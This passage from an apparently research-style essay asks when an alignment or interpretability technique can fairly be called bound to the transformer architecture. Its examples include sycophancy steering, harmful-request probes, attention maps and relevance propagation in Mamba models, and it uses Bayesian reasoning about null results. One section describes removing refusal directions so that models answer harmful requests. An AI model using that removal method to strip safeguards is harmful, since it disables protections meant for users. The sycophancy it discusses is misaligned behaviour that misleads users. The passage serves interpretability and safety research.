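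It is also hard to match models by size. The Universal Transformer has 84 million parameters, compared with 223 million for the ordinary transformer, yet it needs almost four times as much computation. Enlarging it to match the ordinary transformer's parameter count would widen the gap in computation.

When the models being compared differ in something besides architecture, such as depth, a practical remedy is to vary that property among transformers. If steering scores differ by 5 points between a shallow and a deep transformer, a 5-point gap between a transformer and a deeper Mamba model is weak evidence about state-space layers, because depth alone could explain it.

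### What "architecture" refers to

Transformers differ a great deal from one another. Carmichael also ran his error-predicting probes on the Pythia models, which share a training recipe. The signal was about 0.10 in the models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and between 0.21 and 0.38 in the six models with other shapes. No other Pythia model he tested has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the effect of layer count can't be separated from that of head count in these data.

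This could easily distort a matched comparison. The obvious match for a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba model is Pythia 1.4B, which was trained on the same text and scores 0.106. If Mamba scored 0.18, it would seem easier to monitor than a transformer, but it would seem harder if the comparison were with Pythia 1B, which scores 0.246.

Shape doesn't fully explain the difference either. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same width and number of layers and heads, but they score 0.313 and 0.093. In Pythia, the difference also develops during training. The 1B and 1.4B models both scored about 0.30 at the earliest checkpoint Carmichael tested, but only the 1.4B model ended near 0.10.

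The type of attention might also matter. In standard multi-head attention, each head has its own keys and values, the vectors it uses to find and retrieve information from earlier tokens. In grouped-query attention, several heads share them to save memory. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, switched off single heads in six transformers and counted how many of 30 correct answers changed. Switching off the most influential head changed 43% to 63% of the answers in the four models they label multi-head, and 20% in the two they label grouped-query. They conclude that interpretability findings from one type may not carry over to the other.

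Usama and Chang's experiment shows that transformers vary in how much they depend on single heads, but it doesn't show that the attention type is the reason. If it is, "transformer" is too broad a category for a baseline. Three of the four models labeled multi-head appear to be mislabeled. The two Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, and in the first Gemma 2B all the heads share a single set of keys and values. With those labels corrected, the rates for models with shared keys and values range from 20% to 63%, which includes the 47% rate of the one remaining multi-head model. The rates also come from only 30 problems and three layers per model, and Usama and Chang note that switching off a whole head disrupts the model broadly.

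A team should use several transformers of different shapes as its baseline and report how much their results differ. It should also name the property it suspects is responsible for the null result, such as a fixed-size state or the absence of attention, because "architecture" could mean any of these.

### When the present gap is what matters

A company that has to choose a model this month can reasonably object that none of this helps its users, because it can't deploy the results of research that hasn't been done. In the first example, steering removes 22 points of sycophancy from the transformer and 8 from the state-space model, and users will experience that difference whatever its cause.

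Ease of tuning is also a real advantage. A safeguard that works on the first attempt in one model but takes 60 configurations and a specialist in another is worse in the second, even if the final effects are equal. Narang and colleagues take a similar view, and Teja S and colleagues account for tuning effort in their benchmark for the same reason. More effort doesn't always close a gap (it didn't for the Universal Transformer), and transformer methods will keep improving in the meantime.

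I find this convincing for decisions about deployment, where today's best transformer result is the right baseline. It doesn't justify claiming that state-space models are hard to steer, and it gives little help in deciding whether to fund work on adapting the method. The effort curve is much more useful for that funding decision, because a curve that is still rising suggests that more work could improve the results.

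The company should also compare how much sycophancy remains after steering. If the transformer gives sycophantic answers 60% of the time and steering lowers that by 22 points, 38% of its answers are still sycophantic. If the state-space model starts at 40% and steering lowers that by 8 points, 32% are still sycophantic, so users would get fewer sycophantic answers from the model that steering works less well on.

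## What evidence would justify calling a technique architecture-bound

Researchers who call a technique architecture-bound are claiming that no reasonable adaptation will make it work in the new architecture. Most null results are far too weak to support that claim, though a company can still act on today's gap between two models without knowing what causes it.

### What each level of evidence lets a team write

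| Evidence | Sentence it permits |
|---|---|
| A null result in one model | "We did not detect an effect of steering on sycophancy in this model." |
| An interval entirely within the margin, and controls that worked | "In this model, this procedure changes sycophancy by less than 5 points." |
| A documented search in which every configuration failed | "We tried 60 random configurations from these ranges and found none that cut sycophancy by 5 points." |
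| The same failure in several independently trained checkpoints, from several teams | "Steering has failed in all eight state-space models that three teams have tested." |
| An experiment that traces the failure to a missing component | "This kind of steering fails in these models because they lack attention." |
| A proof or a sound general argument | "No method of this kind can work in any model with a fixed-size state." |

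The second sentence needs a margin that the team fixed in advance. Without one, the team can report only an exclusion bound.

Steering failures in eight checkpoints still don't settle whether steering can work in a whole architecture. Even if the checkpoints were a random sample of state-space models, steering could work in as many as 31% of such models and still have at least a 5% chance of failing in all eight. Public checkpoints aren't a random sample, and the teams testing them may not be independent. If three teams all estimate the refusal direction in Falcon-Mamba's residual stream instead of at the write site, they will probably all fail, and their agreement will be evidence only about that recipe.

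Only the last two rows could justify the term "architecture-bound", and a team that uses it should name the component or property responsible. "Bound to attention" and "bound to a memory that grows with the text" are different claims, because a hybrid model could have one of these features without the other.

### How far one null result should move us

Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a technique is architecture-bound. If it is, a test on the new architecture gives a null 95% of the time, and the other 5% are false positives. We also need to know how often a portable technique, one that can work in the new architecture, would give a null anyway. After an afternoon's work with the transformer's settings, that might happen 60% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives

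P(bound | null) = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 28%

After a thorough search with enough prompts and working controls, a portable technique might give a null only 10% of the time. Replacing 0.60 with 0.10 raises the probability that the technique is architecture-bound to 70%, which still leaves a 30% chance that it is portable. These percentages are illustrative, but a null result is much stronger evidence when the search behind it was thorough.

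Repeating the light test may not help. If five teams got nulls after light effort and their failures were unrelated, the probability that the technique is architecture-bound would rise from 28% to 71%. But suppose there is a 50% chance that the standard recipe has a fault that defeats every team, and that a portable technique fails 20% of the time without that fault. One team testing a portable technique still has a 60% chance of a null (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). After five nulls, though, the probability that the technique is architecture-bound is still 28%, because the shared fault would make all five teams fail.

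### Why a mechanism is worth more than another null

A proposed mechanism predicts the results of experiments that nobody has run yet. If steering needs attention, the effect should return when researchers add attention to the model that lacked it, and disappear when they remove attention from a transformer. In a hybrid model, the effect should vary with the amount of attention. Techniques that don't depend on attention should keep working in all of these models. A general fault in the recipe would be unlikely to produce this whole pattern.

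Bosco and Srinivasan tested whether refusal depends on attention. They aligned the activations of a transformer and Falcon-Mamba with a rotation, which can't stretch the activation space to fit. A probe trained on the transformer to detect harmful requests still worked on Falcon-Mamba after the rotation. On the hardest category of prompts, which they had held out, its AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.78 for Falcon-Mamba's own probe. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, AUROC fell to 0.33.

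They also mapped refusal directions between architectures, this time with a more flexible linear map, and removed them from the target model. This made the target answer harmful requests about as often as removing its own direction did, though the effect was weaker in RWKV-6. The larger effect at Zamba2's Mamba layers than at its attention layers is also the opposite of what we would expect if the technique depended on attention. One experiment like this is stronger evidence against that dependence than several more successes at steering Mamba would be, because it tests the proposed cause directly.

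### Restoring the missing component

Suppose the sycophancy team has a precise null result in a state-space model and suspects that the lack of attention explains it. The team believes that in a transformer, attention can still look up the user's mistaken claim, and the vector changes how strongly the answer draws on it. A state-space model has already compressed the claim into its state, so the vector has nothing left to redirect.

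To test this, the team could train small 24-layer models, replacing 0, 1, 3, 6, 12 or all 24 of the state-space layers with attention. The models would share data, tokenizer and width, and have similar parameter counts. Five seeds for each design would require 30 training runs. If the steering effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, a straight-line fit would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 6 points from no attention to all attention.

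The effect may not rise in a straight line. One attention layer might be enough to look up the claim, and the effect would then jump at the first step and stay flat. The team should therefore predict an increase without specifying its shape, and include several designs with little attention.

Adding attention changes more than access to the claim, so the team also needs a sham restoration. It could train five more models in which 12 layers attend only to the current token and the 15 before it, and always place the user's claim at least 200 tokens before the answer. These layers have the same trainable weights as ordinary attention, but even all 12 together reach back only 180 tokens. If steering works in these models too, direct access to the claim can't be the reason. If steering fails, the team can move the claim to within 15 tokens of the answer, and the effect should return.

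Hybrids may also be easier to steer because they are better models in general. The team should check this by steering a second behaviour that doesn't depend on earlier text, such as the tone of the answer. It should also give each model the same tuning budget and fresh test prompts, and confirm that all the models give sycophantic answers at similar rates before steering.

| Result | Most likely reading |
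|---|---|
| Steering sycophancy improves with full attention, but not with the sham, and steering tone works equally well everywhere | The missing attention caused the failure |
| Steering sycophancy improves with the sham as well | Something else about the new layers matters |
| Steering both behaviours improves with full attention | Attention makes these models easier to steer in general |
| Steering sycophancy never improves | Attention isn't the missing piece, or the hybrids don't use it to look up the claim |

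The team can distinguish the two readings in the last row by blocking the attention layers' access to the claim. If sycophancy doesn't fall, the hybrids' sycophancy didn't depend on attention to the claim.

An easier test uses existing hybrid models. A vector can change what attention looks up only if the team adds it before an attention layer. If the vector works this way, adding it after the last attention layer should remove its effect on the first token of the answer. Later tokens are less useful because the model reads its own altered text. Steering near the end of a model often works less well anyway, so the team should compare the drop in effect with the drop at the same depth in a transformer.

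Suppose the full pattern in the first row has an 80% chance of appearing if the technique is bound to attention and a 10% chance if it is portable. If the initial probability that the technique is bound is 70%, seeing the pattern would raise it to about 95%, and not seeing it would lower it to about 35%. Nobody appears to have published this full experiment for an alignment technique, but researchers have tested two simpler claims that a method could not work in Mamba.

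### Attention maps without attention

Researchers can display a transformer's attention weights as a map. Barez and colleagues describe how this led to a wave of attention visualisation and then to a dispute over whether the weights explain a model's behaviour. Mamba doesn't calculate attention weights, so the technique seemed to be limited to architectures that do.

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed that equivalent weights are implicit in Mamba's update rule. For one channel of a layer, the state h and the output y at token t are

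h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + B(t) x(t)

y(t) = C(t) h(t)

A controls how much of the old state survives, B how much of the input x enters, and C how the layer reads the state. All three depend on the current token. Substituting each state into the next gives the output as a weighted sum of all the inputs so far, in which the weight of token j at token i is

α(i, j) = C(i) × A(i) × A(i−1) × … × A(j+1) × B(j)

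Suppose the state is a single number, B and C are always 1, and A is 0.9 at the second token and 0.1 at the third. The third output is then x(3) + 0.1 x(2) + 0.09 x(1). The 0.1 at the third token erases most of the state, so both earlier tokens get little weight. In a transformer, the raw score between two tokens depends only on those two, whereas here every token in between can reduce the earlier token's weight.

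Unlike attention weights, Mamba's weights can also be negative, because Mamba lacks the softmax that makes a transformer's weights positive and makes them sum to 1. A small vision Mamba also has 384 weight matrices per layer, one for each channel, while a comparable transformer has three, one for each attention head. Ali and colleagues average the matrices over channels to get one map per layer, but positive and negative weights can cancel out.

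Ali and colleagues tested the maps on image classifiers by blacking out patches of each image in order of importance. When the most important patches are removed first, a good map makes accuracy fall quickly, so a smaller area under the accuracy curve is better. With the maps of successive layers multiplied together, the area was 18.8% for Mamba and 20.6% for the transformer. When the least important patches are removed first, a larger area is better, and it was 41.9% for Mamba and 43.5% for the transformer. Mamba scored lower in both orders, which may only mean that missing patches reduce its accuracy more. Ali and colleagues warn against using these scores to rank one model as more explainable than another.

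Later work found limits in the hidden-attention maps. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, trained small Mamba models to copy a string of 50 tokens. A correct map of this task should show a clear diagonal line linking each copied token to its source. On Mamba-2, the hidden-attention maps had an average precision of 0.49 (1 is perfect), while the best version of LaTIM, their own method, reached 0.86. LaTIM also tracks each token's contribution through the convolution before the state-space layer and the gate after it, both of which the hidden-attention matrix leaves out.

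The convolution also interfered with attention knockout, a related method that blocks the connection between two tokens to see whether a prediction depends on it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) reports that subtracting one hidden-attention weight often failed to cut the connection in Mamba-2.8b. The convolution spans four tokens, so a token's information also reaches the next three positions and can travel on from there. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) later presented a version of knockout for both Mamba and Mamba-2.

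The original claim was therefore true only of ready-made softmax weights. Researchers can calculate how much each earlier token contributes whenever a layer's memory update is linear in the old state, as it is in Mamba. An older recurrent network that passes its whole memory through a nonlinear function at each step has no such exact weights. The technique is therefore much better described as needing a linear update than as needing attention.

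### Relevance propagation in Mamba

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a prediction by dividing the model's output score among the input features, working backwards one layer at a time. It is designed to keep the total relevance the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. The simplest version multiplies each input by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that input.

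*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) found that this version badly violated conservation in Mamba and gave poor explanations. The paper measured faithfulness by removing features in two orders, least relevant first and most relevant first, and comparing the areas under the two curves of the model's score. On an image classifier, the simple version scored −0.02, no better than a random ranking. An existing variant with a special rule for normalisation layers scored 2.55.

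They worked through the equations for each part of a Mamba block and found that three parts failed to conserve relevance. Their method, MambaLRP, changes the rule for each of the three. The last column shows the image classifier's score with only that change left out.

| Component | Why conservation fails | MambaLRP's change | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU activation, y = x × σ(x) | The gradient adds an extra term, σ′(x) × x² | Treat σ(x) as a constant | 4.62 |
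| Selective state-space layer | A, B and C also depend on the input, so the gradient flows through them too | Treat A, B and C as constants | 0.14 |
| Gate, y = a × b | Both factors depend on the input, so relevance doubles | Treat half of the product as a constant | 4.02 |

With all three changes, the score was 4.72. The problem is easiest to see in the gate, which multiplies two values, a and b. If a is 3 and b is 2, the output is 6, but the gradient method assigns 6 units of relevance through each factor, or 12 in total. Treating half of the product as constant halves both amounts, so the total equals the output.

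Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had correctly traced most of the failure to Mamba's state-space layer, which transformers lack. When they left out their rule for that layer, almost all of the benefit disappeared. But the technique wasn't architecture-bound, because changing a few rules fixed it. Finding the component responsible for a failure explains why a technique fails as written, but researchers also have to look for a way around that component before calling the technique architecture-bound. A good diagnosis often suggests one. Transformers had needed similar changes, and earlier work had improved explanations of them by treating the softmax and normalisation steps as constants.

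MambaLRP also has limits. In the preprint *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) applied it to VMamba, an image model with a different block design. The relevance typically differed from the model's score by 31% in the smaller version and 19% in the larger one. They point out that VMamba has more constant terms, such as biases, than the image model in the original study, and that these terms absorb relevance without passing it to any input.

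Kakati and Puhan's own method explains the difference between an image's score and that of a reference image, such as random noise. The constants cancel in that difference, and conservation becomes almost exact. The two methods explain different quantities, so their conservation errors aren't directly comparable. Explanations improved much less than conservation did. With removed pixels replaced by the average colour, the new method scored 4.16 and MambaLRP 3.88 on the smaller model. With the pixels blurred instead, the methods were equivalent on the larger model within a preset margin of 0.10, but on the smaller one the new method passed only a test for being no worse than MambaLRP.

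Many different explanations can also satisfy conservation. Using a black reference image instead of an average-coloured one conserved relevance equally well, but the two maps had a rank correlation of only 0.11. Relevance also doesn't predict the effects of interventions. With noise as the reference, the method attributed 30% of the score difference to information carried in the state. When Kakati and Puhan stopped the model from carrying that information forward, the score rose by 29% of the difference instead of falling. Judging whether LRP "works" in Mamba therefore requires specifying whether it should conserve relevance, rank inputs well or predict the effects of interventions.

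### A dependence that partly held up

The closest thing to a confirmed dependence on architecture comes from LaTIM. Pitorro and Treviso wanted to divide each Mamba layer's output exactly into contributions from single tokens. The convolution adds information from several neighbouring tokens, and the SiLU activation then transforms the sum. Because SiLU(a + b) isn't equal to SiLU(a) + SiLU(b), the contributions can't be separated exactly.

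If this explanation is right, the exact method should work in a Mamba model without the activation. Pitorro and Treviso continued training a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 with different activations. They included a control that kept SiLU but had the extra training, to separate the effect of the activation from that of the training.

| Activation | Error in the last third of layers | Alignment error in translation | Translation quality |
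|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, original | 0.57 | 0.47 | 83.4 |
| SiLU, extra training | 0.54 | 0.46 | 83.6 |
| ReLU | 1.07 | 0.51 | 82.8 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.46 | 83.3 |

Removing the activation eliminated the error, as predicted, while extra training alone barely changed it. Exact token contributions therefore depend on a property that standard Mamba lacks, and getting them requires changing the model. But a useful map doesn't require that change, since the approximate method on an unmodified Mamba matched source words to their translations almost as well (an alignment error of 0.47 against 0.46). The obstacle also comes from mixing tokens before a nonlinear step, which a designer could do in any architecture.

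A counting argument can show a stronger dependence on architecture. Suppose a recurrent model's state can hold 1 million bits, and its vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, so each token takes 17 bits to specify. Specifying an arbitrary text of 100,000 tokens then takes 1.7 million bits, which is more than the state can hold, so some different texts must leave the model in exactly the same state. No probe that reads only the final state can tell those texts apart, however much work goes into it. The argument doesn't apply to a standard transformer, whose stored keys and values grow with the text.

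This impossibility is real but narrow, because ordinary text is repetitive and compresses well, most safeguards need only a few facts about it, and a monitor could keep its own copy. Other theorems can be even less relevant to a technique. For example, Ali and colleagues state that one channel of a selective state-space layer can express every function that a single attention head can. That result is about what a layer could compute with suitable weights, so it doesn't show what a trained model does or whether steering will work on it.

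There seems to be no published case in which an alignment technique such as steering, probing or a lens failed under every reasonable adaptation because the new architecture lacked a component. Such cases may be rare, or few people may have looked for them thoroughly and published what they found.

### Where the prior comes from

Researchers can base the prior that a technique is architecture-bound, 20% in the example, first on what the technique reads or changes. It should be fairly low for a steering vector that acts on the residual stream, provided the new model has a residual stream, and high for a method that switches off individual attention heads. Researchers can then look at how similar techniques fared. Attention maps and LRP both seemed not to work in Mamba but did after some redesign, which is a reason to lower the prior the next time someone claims a technique is architecture-bound.

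But that record contains only published results. If 20 of 100 thorough attempts to move a technique to a new architecture involve bound techniques, the rates used above give 27 nulls (19 from bound techniques and 8 from portable ones) and 73 apparent successes. If teams publish 60% of the successes and 10% of the nulls, the literature will contain about 44 successes and 3 nulls. A reader who took the share of published results that are nulls, about 6%, as the prior would conclude after a thorough null that the technique has a 38% chance of being bound, when the correct figure is 70%.

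Selective publication can also favor nulls, because a surprising failure on a new architecture may interest readers more than a technique that works as usual. If teams published 60% of the nulls and only 10% of the successes, about 69% of published attempts would be nulls. With 69% as the prior, the same thorough null would make the technique seem 95% likely to be architecture-bound.

Selective publication may not bias what we infer from a single study. If the chance of publication depends only on whether the result is null, it multiplies the 95% and the 10% in Bayes' rule by the same amount and cancels out. Selective publication still distorts the prior and any count of how many teams have failed. A public register of planned attempts would fix much of this, because readers could see how many teams had tried without reporting a result.

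Until such a register exists, a team should show its conclusion under several priors. The last column below adds a successful restoration test, using the same 80% and 10% as before.

| Prior that the technique is bound | After a null with light effort | After a null with thorough effort | After a thorough null and a successful restoration test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 33% | 80% |
| 20% | 28% | 70% | 95% |
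| 50% | 61% | 90% | 99% |

If the only evidence is a thorough null result, readers who initially put the probability that the technique is architecture-bound at 5% and at 50% will still disagree widely. The restoration test brings their estimates much closer together, so a team that can run only one more experiment should usually choose that test over another replication of the null.
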